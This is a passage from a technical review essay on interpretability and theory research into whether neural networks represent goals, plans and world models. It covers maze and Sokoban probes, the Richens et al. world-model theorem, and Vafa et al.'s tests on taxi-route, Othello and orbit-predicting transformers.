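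The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75 to 60 per cent after the model had reasoned. A separate probe for upcoming moves improved from 41.5 to 66.5 per cent on the next move, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before reasoning gave better predictions, although the probe got only 7.3 per cent of five-move sequences right. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the activations from representing the general layout towards representing the next move. That seems plausible, but after reasoning the model is about to output its next move, so decoding that move is weak evidence of a plan.

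Even a perfect map would not show that reaching G is the model's goal, because a model told to avoid that square, or to count the walls, might represent the square's position just as well. Running the same probe under such instructions would show how much of the signal depends on the task. The interventions are also inconclusive. Only replacing activations in all layers at once changed the model's moves, and if the replacement covers the whole grid description, this is close to giving the model a different grid.

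### Moving the cheese inside the network

A smaller network gives clearer evidence that an internal representation of a goal's location guides behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner.

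In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations that correspond to the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with ones from a different maze. This changed the preferred move at a decision point in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the network towards the corresponding part of the maze, though less reliably than moving the real cheese.

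The network therefore uses the location, but the edit changes something more like a belief than a desire, because the network still heads for cheese but goes to the wrong place for it. Its goal, if it has one, lies in how the later layers respond to these channels, and that response varies. Using distances in the maze, Mini and colleagues predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. They conclude that the network has several goals that depend on context. One could also describe it as having a single preference that weighs nearby cheese against the corner, and the experiments don't distinguish between these descriptions.

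### Testing definitions of planning

Planning is easier to define than a goal, and some definitions come with causal tests. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count a system as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable.

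Their probes read off, for each square, how the agent would next enter it and which way it would next push a box off it. Adding the probes' direction vectors to the last layer's activations made the agent take the longer of two routes in 98.8 per cent of attempts, and push a box along the longer route in 80.6 per cent. Random vectors of similar size had these effects in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts. The evidence that the network evaluates routes is weaker, since it consists largely of examples in which the network appears to replace a blocked route with a longer one.

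In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how a similar network builds plans by extending them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold plans cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. They call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal, which may differ from the goal it was trained for. This label depends on treating the strength of the plan activations as a measure of value, although they note several differences from an ordinary value function.

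Training penalised every step, but the network's plan channels don't represent the length of a route. The network still generally takes the shorter route, because a shorter plan connects the box to the target sooner. Someone searching the activations for an explicit preference for short routes would therefore miss this tendency, even though it is visible in how the network plays.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a language model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. Being able to decode the future word isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the later outputs of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which requires no planning. When Qwen-3 14B completes "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" help it choose "an" over "a", and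 switching such features off makes "an" less likely. In rhyming couplets, however, the Qwen models often identified a rhyme early but rarely chose the words before it to lead up to it.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows that probes can decode information from a model's activations that the model barely uses. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models tested, probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break. Replacing those activations redirected the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in the others, which relied on the rhyme word in the first line instead.

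*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more general success across 23 models, where adding vectors changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. This shows that the models can prepare for a word when researchers push them towards it, but they may still rarely do so without that push.

A network can also find a good plan and then not follow it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the chess network Leela, which other researchers had shown to look ahead at future moves. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output, where a quieter move often replaced it. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, and in 97 per cent of them Leela's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the one it chose. Later layers increasingly favoured safe play, and steering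 the network against this tendency recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. An observer who had found only the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted that Leela would play the correct move in all of these puzzles.

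## The theorem that general agents contain world models

The studies in the previous section each searched inside a particular network. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead proves a theorem about every agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals. It concludes that such an agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whatever its architecture or training. What we can infer from this about a trained network depends on the paper's definitions of "general agent" and "world model", and on whether the network meets the theorem's assumptions.

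### Goal depth and failure rate

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and never chooses at random.

A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. Composite goals combine simple ones in sequence or as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

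A bounded goal-conditioned agent has a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds)

If the best policy for the robot succeeds 80 per cent of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.25 must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates of the transition probabilities, each within some error of the true value. A transition probability is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. This definition requires more than the map that Arghal and colleagues decoded from GPT-OSS-20B, which showed where things were but not where each move would lead.

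### Finding the point where the choice switches

The proof consists of a procedure for working out transition probabilities from an agent's choices. Take the mouse on the icy floor, which lands on the right with probability p = 0.75 when it aims right from the middle square. An experimenter who doesn't know p can give the mouse a goal with two alternatives:

- Step left first. Then aim right from the middle ten times, landing on the right at most k times.
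- Step right first. Then aim right from the middle ten times, landing on the right more than k times.

The first step doesn't count as one of the ten attempts, but it commits the mouse to one alternative. After that, success depends only on the ice. The number of successful landings follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

| k | Chance of at most k landings on the right | Chance of more than k | Best first step |
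|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.78 | right |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.53 | right |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.24 | left |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.06 | left |

As k rises, a perfect mouse switches from right to left at k = 8. The algorithm estimates p as (k − 0.5)/10, which gives 0.75. The exact match is partly luck, because ten attempts can only give estimates 0.1 apart. A mouse with a δ of 0.2 could also switch at k = 7, because a 0.47 chance of success is more than 80 per cent of 0.53. It could not switch at any other k, so the estimate would be either 0.65 or 0.75. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome gives the whole world model.

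Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt involves two simple goals and the first step adds one more. In terms of depth, Richens and colleagues prove that

|estimate − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

(The proof of this general bound uses the slightly simpler estimate k/10.) For p = 0.75, the largest possible errors are:

| Maximum depth n | δ = 0 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
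| 21 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 201 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.043 |

Depth matters more than reliability. An agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 201 has the same error bound as a perfect agent at depth 21. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster than the table suggests, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n. The bound is weaker for rare events, relative to their probability p. If p is 0.01, a perfect agent at depth 21 could still produce an error of 0.03, three times p, so agents with limited depth need not learn about unlikely transitions.

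### Agents that only look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove separately that the result fails for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. A mouse whose goal is to be on the right after one move only has to know which move is more likely to get it there, so it would make the same choice whether aiming right worked 51 or 99 per cent of the time.

The proof considers environments in which every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal whatever the transition probabilities are, so perfect one-step behaviour is compatible with any value of any single transition probability. An agent that behaves this way may still know something about its environment, since its choices show which of two actions is at least as likely to produce an outcome, but a ranking of actions is not a world model under this definition.

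This requirement makes the theorem more informative than the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, according to which anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem treats any deterministic policy as a model, even one that always takes the same action, like that of the mouse that always turns left.

### The experiment

Real agents may do well on some goals and fail completely on others of the same depth. Their failure rate is then 1, and the theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues tested whether the extraction still works for such agents. They used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible outcomes.

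They trained ten agents at each of 11 levels of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. The extraction used a simpler kind of goal, a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. At every level of experience and every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals. The average error of the recovered probabilities was nevertheless fairly low for the more experienced agents:

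| Depth setting | 500 steps of experience | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.097 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.058 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth beyond 50 hardly helped, probably because the remaining error came from the agents' own estimates. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent tried each combination about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to where the error in the recovered model levelled off.

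These agents were designed to build an explicit model of the environment from experience and plan with it, unlike neural networks trained only to achieve goals. The extraction algorithm used only their choices, so the experiment shows that it can recover a model from behaviour, even when the agents violate the theorem's assumptions. The experiment does not show whether the algorithm would recover a model from a network without a built-in one, which is the more interesting question for AI systems. Richens and colleagues suggest trying it on existing agents that accept goals in the same logical notation.

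### Recoverable, represented or used

In the theorem, an agent "contains" a world model if someone could work one out from its policy. A lookup table can meet this condition. On the icy floor, a list of the mouse's first step for each k ("right" for 0 to 7, "left" for 8 and 9) is enough to estimate p. No entry is a probability, and the mouse can follow the list without calculating one.

The proof uses only about as many goals per transition as there are attempts. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so a table of answers for ten attempts would need only about 20,000 entries. A network trained on exactly these goals could memorise the answers. Good performance on many other goals would be better evidence that it calculates them, because the number of possible goals grows too quickly with depth for any real system to store an answer to every one.

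Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model, for example to plan. The conference version (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain" is closer to what they prove. A network's policy depends on its activations, so the information must be present there in some form, though perhaps not one that a probe could read. The method can also miss an accurate model if the agent plans badly, because the agent's choices may not reveal it. A probe might still find the model in that case.

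The definition should do well on the random-network control. The algorithm returns an estimate for any policy, including that of an untrained network, but there is no reason to expect an untrained network's estimates to match the true probabilities. An experimenter who doesn't know the true probabilities would need separate evidence that the agent is competent. If the mouse switches at k = 5, the estimate of p is 0.45, but the mouse's choices alone don't show whether it has misjudged the ice or is bad at choosing between the alternatives.

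### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem assumes that the agent chooses its actions deterministically and sees its whole environment, which excludes many trained networks. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If agents can choose at random, the theorem requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that picks between the mouse's two alternatives by coin flip always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, because the two alternatives' chances of success add up to 1, but its choices carry no information about p. For any fixed failure rate below one half, the error still shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/√n as the depth n grows.

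The result for hidden states is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Suppose the mouse can't tell which square it is in. The goals have no time limit, so if it moves at random for long enough, it will still try to move right from the middle square ten times. Its only real decision is the first step, and it must know p to get that right. Cifuentes points out that the mouse could then achieve its goal without knowing that it had, because the goal refers to true states that it can't observe.

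This keeps the theorem true but makes the goals less like anything an agent would normally pursue. If the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, and every state looks the same, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so nobody could recover them from it. Cifuentes also suspects the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) treats partial observability differently, by having agents bet on future observations. Suppose two histories end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each by a clear margin. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories will do badly on one of the bets. Good average performance therefore requires different memory states for the two histories. This conclusion is about the agent's internal state, but it leaves open what form the memory must take.

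Even perfect betting may not reveal the probabilities, because an agent bets the same way on an event with a 60 per cent chance as on one with a 90 per cent chance. Nayebi shows that the probabilities can be recovered if the agent can choose between each bet and a lottery with known odds. Varying those odds reveals where the agent switches, much as varying k did for the mouse. These results require only low average regret (the shortfall from the best possible success rate) over the tested bets, rather than a guarantee for every goal.

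### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object to the assumption that an agent has the same maximum failure rate for all goals. Suppose an agent achieves some goal 90 per cent as often as the best policy. If a longer goal requires achieving that goal seven times in a row, the agent will succeed at most 48 per cent as often as the best policy. With enough repetitions, the ratio falls below any fixed level, so an imperfect agent cannot keep to the same maximum failure rate for goals of unlimited depth.

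This argument assumes that the agent handles each repetition as it would the original goal. It also doesn't rule out good performance on the few goals used in the proof by Richens and colleagues. But it weakens their claim that even unreliable agents must have accurate world models if n is large enough. For a real agent, δ will probably rise with n, and the error bound may stop improving or get worse.

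Lu and colleagues therefore test each transition separately. Their alternatives are exactly r successes in n attempts or exactly r + 1. A perfect agent switches where p is about (r + 1)/(n + 1), which locates p more precisely. For transitions that pass the test, with δ below 0.5, they prove that

|estimate − p| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ)

With 100 attempts, a δ of 0.01 and p = 0.75, the error is at most 0.007. But the second term doesn't shrink as n grows, so if δ is 0.2, the bound never falls below about 0.06, whereas the bound of Richens and colleagues goes to zero. The new bound is better for agents that are very reliable on goals of moderate depth.

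The experimenter also needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide whether a transition passes. The test can therefore check an agent's knowledge of an environment that the experimenter already understands, such as a simulator, but it can't be used to learn about the environment from the agent.

Lu and colleagues ran the test on ten agents that planned with models built from 4,000 steps of exploration. With δ at 0.01, the share of sampled transitions that passed was 26 per cent at n = 25, 7.3 per cent at n = 100 and 3.2 per cent at n = 400. With δ at 0.10, the figures were 46, 29 and 25 per cent. So even in an environment with 20 states, the agents met the strict standard for only a small share of the transitions.

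In a maze with 625 states, the researchers put a key and a door at transitions that passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed. The agent reached the key and door by near-optimal routes, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. The results were less clear in an Atari-based environment. With δ at 0.01, the reported average error rose from 0.028 at n = 10 to 0.053 at n = 100, where the theorem's error bound for transitions that pass is only about 0.01. Either the average includes transitions that failed, or passing was a less reliable sign of accuracy in this environment.

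## Whether a sequence predictor has learned the rules behind its data

The extraction method of Richens and colleagues needs an agent that accepts goals, but many networks only predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word, chess move or turn on a taxi route. If hidden rules produced the sequences, we can still compare the sequences a network would produce with the ones the rules allow, to test whether it has learned the rules.

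### States and continuations

A deterministic finite automaton is a simple formal model of such rules. It has a finite list of states, and in each state every symbol either leads to one next state or is illegal. Suppose a mouse is in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts in square 3 and moves one square left (L) or right (R) at a time. The squares are the states, L is illegal in square 1, and R is illegal in square 5. An observer sees only the moves.

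The histories L and RLL both end in square 2, so the same sequences of further moves are legal after each. The history LR ends in square 3. Both L and R are legal next moves from either square, but LL is legal only from square 3, so it takes two moves to tell the squares apart.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, generalises this. Two histories are equivalent if they allow exactly the same continuations. A finite automaton can describe a set of sequences if and only if the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest such automaton has one state per class, so we can define its states by the continuations they allow, without referring to the squares.

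In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a network as having recovered the automaton if, after every legal history, it can generate every legal continuation and no illegal ones. Because networks give every symbol some probability, they count a symbol as accepted only if its probability exceeds a threshold, usually 1 per cent.

"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proves that a network recovers the automaton that defines the legal sequences exactly when, after every legal history, it accepts all the legal next symbols and no others. But a network can get nearly every next symbol right and still have learned almost nothing about the rules. One example is a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A model that always gives the seven columns equal probability proposes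 a legal move in over 99 per cent of positions, although it ignores the board.

Vafa and colleagues therefore test longer continuations. To compute their compression metric, they take two histories that lead to the same state, sample 30 continuations from the network after the first, and check whether the network accepts every step of those continuations after the second. The pair fails if the network rejects any step, and the score is the average share of pairs that pass.

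Their distinction metrics take two histories that lead to different states. The true boundary between the states is the set of continuations that are legal after the first history but become illegal after the second at their last symbol. For squares 3 and 2, the boundary up to length four is LL, LRLL and RLLL. The network has a boundary of its own, defined by what it accepts instead of what is legal. The two scores are then:

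recall = share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first history but not after the second

precision = share of the network's boundary that is legal after the first history but not after the second

A network that always gives L and R equal probability passes every compression test, because its predictions don't depend on the history, but its recall is zero. A good measure therefore has to include both kinds of test.

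### Taxi routes and Othello games

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on routes through Manhattan and then applied the metrics to them. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by the turns as compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

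| Training data | Top prediction is a legal turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest routes | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The two shortest-route networks could have low recall even if they had learned the map. An ideal predictor of shortest routes would also score badly on recall, because it would give almost no probability to most legal turns, which never occur on such routes. This explanation does not apply to the third network, which was trained on random walks that take every legal turn, so its compression score of 0.50 is a more informative failure.

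That score is sensitive to the choice of threshold. At 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the random-walk network scored 0.79 for compression and still had almost perfect distinction scores. At 0.0001 per cent, compression rose to 0.99 but recall fell to 0.11. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is incoherent at every threshold, which is true by their definition, but its failures look much milder at 0.01 per cent. It is also severe to fail a pair for one rejected step. If continuations averaged 30 turns, each pair would involve 900 checks, and a network that failed one check in a thousand, independently, would score only 0.41.

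To visualise the errors, the researchers sampled routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and drew the map that the routes implied. They kept the real streets wherever a route was legal. At the first illegal turn, they added whichever new street let the route continue legally for longest. The resulting map has streets labelled north-west that run east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they took correct routes and introduced random errors at the same rate as the network's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random.

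Detours also caused failures. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-route network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent. With 10 per cent replaced, it fell to 8 per cent. The random-walk network produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74 per cent of the time with three-quarters replaced. That last figure fell to 51 per cent when each replacement was the legal turn to which the network gave the lowest probability.

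The training data mattered just as much in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that other researchers had trained to predict moves and had probed for the state of the board. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression and 0.27 for distinction recall, while the one trained on artificially generated games scored 0.98 and 1.00. A trained network can therefore come close to meeting the definition. The championship network's task was also different, because two games that reach the same board may reveal different styles of play. Even a perfect predictor of tournament moves could correctly predict different continuations for them.

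### A good map and a poor sense of position

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the activations of the random-walk taxi network and reached a different conclusion about its map. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections. A probe given the network's state and a legal move identified the next intersection 89.2 per cent of the time. The network also uses this information. When they edited the activations to put the taxi at a different intersection, its next move was usually right for the new position.

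They trace the illegal turns to errors in how the network tracks its location. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns in its activations. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, the pattern for another can dominate, and the network may then output a turn that is legal only there. This happens mostly on long rides that are still far from their destination. Such cases made up 0.1 per cent of situations in ordinary rides but 5.4 per cent in the rides used to draw the map.

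The compression failures have a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories, and in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations indicated the correct shared intersection after both histories. When they kept the histories the same but moved the destination further away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The failures apparently reflected problems later in the ride rather than a failure to recognise that two routes had reached the same place.

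Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised the share of rides without illegal turns from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. It also raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69, which left about two-thirds of the original shortfall from a perfect score of 1.

These results undermine the inference from bad outputs to a bad map, but they don't show that the network meets the original definition, which concerns only its outputs. The inference is better supported for the shortest-route network, since Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7 per cent of its intersections. The output metrics had also ranked it well below the random-walk network.

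Longer training also helps, so some of the original failure was due to stopping early. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained networks on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 for compression and completed 85 per cent of routes when three-quarters of its turns were replaced at random. A transformer also trained to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71 and completed 95 per cent.

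### Searching for an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, propose a weaker criterion that needs no threshold. A network is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence that can continue. It may ignore any number of other legal moves. They use the weaker criterion because examples alone are not enough, in general, to learn exactly which sequences are legal, even when a finite automaton can describe the rules. Learning to produce only legal sequences is possible under reasonable assumptions.

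Nobody can check every legal sequence of chess moves, so researchers search for counterexamples, which are legal sequences after which the network makes an illegal move. An adversary plays White and always moves legally, and the network plays Black. The strongest adversary picks the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

Researchers trained 24 networks on six collections of random, human or computer games, using four training objectives, and played 1,000 games against each network. Networks trained on the largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time in ordinary test games, but none of the 24 was sound, meaning that none always chose legal moves. The strongest adversary forced an illegal move in at least 97 per cent of games against every network trained on random games.

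A network trained on 16 million human games did much better, making an illegal move in about 38 per cent of games. However, much of its apparent command of the rules came from staying in familiar positions. Those games began with openings from its training data, and when they began with 60 random legal moves instead, the figure rose to 86 per cent. Even against an opponent that moved at random, the network made an illegal move in half the games with random openings, compared with 11 per cent of those with familiar ones.

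Some failures have a less interesting cause, which is game length. Many networks broke down once a game exceeded 150 moves, the maximum in training. Soundness also allows no exceptions, so a chess master who once overlooked a check would fail. The success rates are more informative than the pass-or-fail verdict because they show how far a network is from soundness and which kinds of training help. Training on more games helped consistently, but training the network to report the state of the board made little difference.

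As with the taxi network, an illegal move doesn't show that the relevant information is missing. Balogh and Jelasity used a probe to decode the board from the activations. For one of the networks trained on human games, 98 per cent of the illegal moves that another adversary provoked were also illegal on the decoded board, so the activations nearly always contained enough information to rule the move out.

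### What a network learns from a few examples

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests how a network learns a new task, whereas the tests above all examine the task it was trained for. Any learner that sees only a few examples must favour some generalisations over others, and this tendency is called its inductive bias. A network that has learned the states behind its data should favour generalisations based on those states.

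In the corridor, we could label each square 0 or 1 at random, then fine-tune the network on 100 histories, each paired with the label of the square where it ends. If the network generalises by square, it will give the same label to new histories that end in the same square. Over many random labellings, it should often give different labels to histories that end in different squares. The inductive-bias probe scores both properties on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

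Vafa and colleagues ran almost the same test, but let the agent in the corridor stay put as well. A transformer that always predicted legal moves scored 0.48 for treating sequences that led to the same square alike and 0.68 for distinguishing sequences that led to different squares. An LSTM, an older design that carries a memory from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

In Othello, a transformer trained to predict moves scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe, while one that started the new tasks from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning Othello had not helped. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned both to say which colour had more pieces, the Othello-trained model was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the other 75.4 per cent. The probe did not detect this obvious benefit of training, although better probe scores did correlate with better performance on such tasks across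 the five designs tested.

The networks also tended to treat two different boards alike if they had the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned which moves were legal instead of the full board. The taxi network suggests that a network can learn both the legal moves and the full state. It represents intersections with the same legal turns by similar patterns but still distinguishes nearly all of them. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this grouping makes the network more reliable, because if it confuses two such intersections, it still makes a legal turn.

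### Orbits without Newton's law

In the best-known application of the inductive-bias probe, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine what happens next. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on small sets of numbers calculated from that state, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

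They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet and searched for a short formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

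The strange formulas don't show that the network uses five laws of gravity, because a search for short formulas may return a different odd result for each sample if the network's predictions are inaccurate. The task was also made harder because the network could not have worked out a planet's mass from the positions, since that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. The researchers partly allowed for this by supplying two known forces from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the motion does reveal the masses, and the formula was still wrong.

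*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the network's failure to how its data was encoded. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions no more similarly than distant ones. After training, positions could be recovered only roughly from the symbols' representations, with an R² of about 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network could hardly calculate distances or forces.

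Liu and colleagues trained transformers on simpler orbits, using the coordinates themselves and adding noise to the inputs so that small errors didn't build up. When a network's input contained 100 past positions, probes recovered the parameters of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998 and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. When the input contained only two positions, the R² was about 0.999 for the forces and 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

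The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately over long periods, but a tester looking only for Newtonian forces might have concluded that it had no world model. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test for a world model specified in advance.

The reply didn't repeat the inductive-bias probe, so we don't know whether the Newtonian network would use forces in a new task. Reading forces from the network may also be easier than it appears. Over a short time step, the force is roughly proportional to the next position minus twice the current position plus the previous one. A network that predicts the next position accurately and keeps the other two in its activations would therefore nearly pass this test, even if it didn't use forces to make the prediction.

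### Do the results apply to language models?

The taxi, chess and orbit networks were trained only on moves or coordinates, whereas language models are also trained on text about maps, rules and physics. There is much less evidence on language models. Vafa and colleagues tested eight of them on puzzles about three people in three seats, where the state is the set of seatings that fit the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored 0.21 for compression. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best compression score, 0.53.

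In this test, a model fails if it judges any of five further statements possible after one set of clues but impossible after an equivalent set. A model that judged each statement correctly 84 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would also score about 0.21. GPT-4's score could therefore come from a model that usually tracks the puzzle's state but makes frequent mistakes, or from one that doesn't track the state at all.

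The 2025 study included a small test of three more advanced models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Vafa and colleagues gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the other forces. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt called the forces only "outcomes", so a model first had to recognise that they were forces. A model could fail to do this and still apply Newton's law correctly if told what it was predicting.

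## Whether the state of the world is represented inside the network

The taxi network trained on random walks failed many tests of its outputs, although a probe could nearly always read the taxi's position from its activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition based on activations instead of outputs. Under this definition, a network has a world model if a simple function can turn its activations into a simplified description of the world.

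### Two routes to the same state

Take the mouse in the corridor of five squares again, with a network that sees only its moves, L or R. The definition compares two ways of finding out where the mouse is:

```
X (moves) ---f1---> Z (activations) ---f2---> Y (next move)
^                   |
| observation       | probe g
|                   v
W (world) ---φ----> M (number of the square)
```

W is the whole scene, including details that don't matter, such as the colour of the mouse. Someone watching the corridor can go straight from W to M by noting the square (φ). The other route goes through the network. Observation turns the scene into a list of moves, the network's early layers (f1) turn the moves into activations, and a probe (g) reads a square from the activations. The network contains the world model M if both routes always give the same answer:

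g(f1(observation of w)) = φ(w), for every state w of the world

Mathematicians say that such a diagram commutes. M is then a kind of homomorphic image of the process behind the data, meaning a copy that drops detail but keeps the structure of interest. Few networks are perfect, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept approximate agreement.

The definition requires M to match only the current state. It leaves out the effects of actions, which are all that Richens and colleagues' definition covers. It is stricter than tests of outputs in one way, because a program that predicts every noughts and crosses board by looking up the moves in a stored list would pass those tests but would have no world model under this definition.

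### Excluding trivial cases

If g could be any function at all, nearly every network would qualify. The activations might hold nothing more than a copy of the moves, and g could work out the square by itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore restrict g to a class of simple functions chosen in advance, such as linear ones, and φ to functions that are mathematically simple or that people can understand. They then add further conditions:

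| Condition | What it requires | A case that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read the state from the input | The square in the corridor, given only the moves |
| Emergent | No equally simple function can read the state from the output | The square, if the network's task is to name it |
| Causal | The state in M determines at least some aspect of the output | A state in activations that later layers ignore |

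The corridor fails the first condition because the square is 3 plus the number of R moves minus the number of L moves. This is a linear function of the input, so even a perfect linear probe would not show that the network had learned anything. The same problem arises in less obvious cases. A linear probe can recover the rough locations of places from counts of which words appear near each other. Floris Takens proved that a long enough series of readings from a single sensor usually contains enough information to reconstruct the full state of a system with many variables.

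The causal condition can be complete, meaning that M determines the whole output, or partial. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues found a single unit that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. They could make the network write positive or negative text by fixing the unit at different values. The unit is only partially causal because it influences the tone but doesn't determine the next character. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect that world models in general-purpose systems will also be local, meaning that they apply only to some inputs.

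### The board inside Othello-GPT

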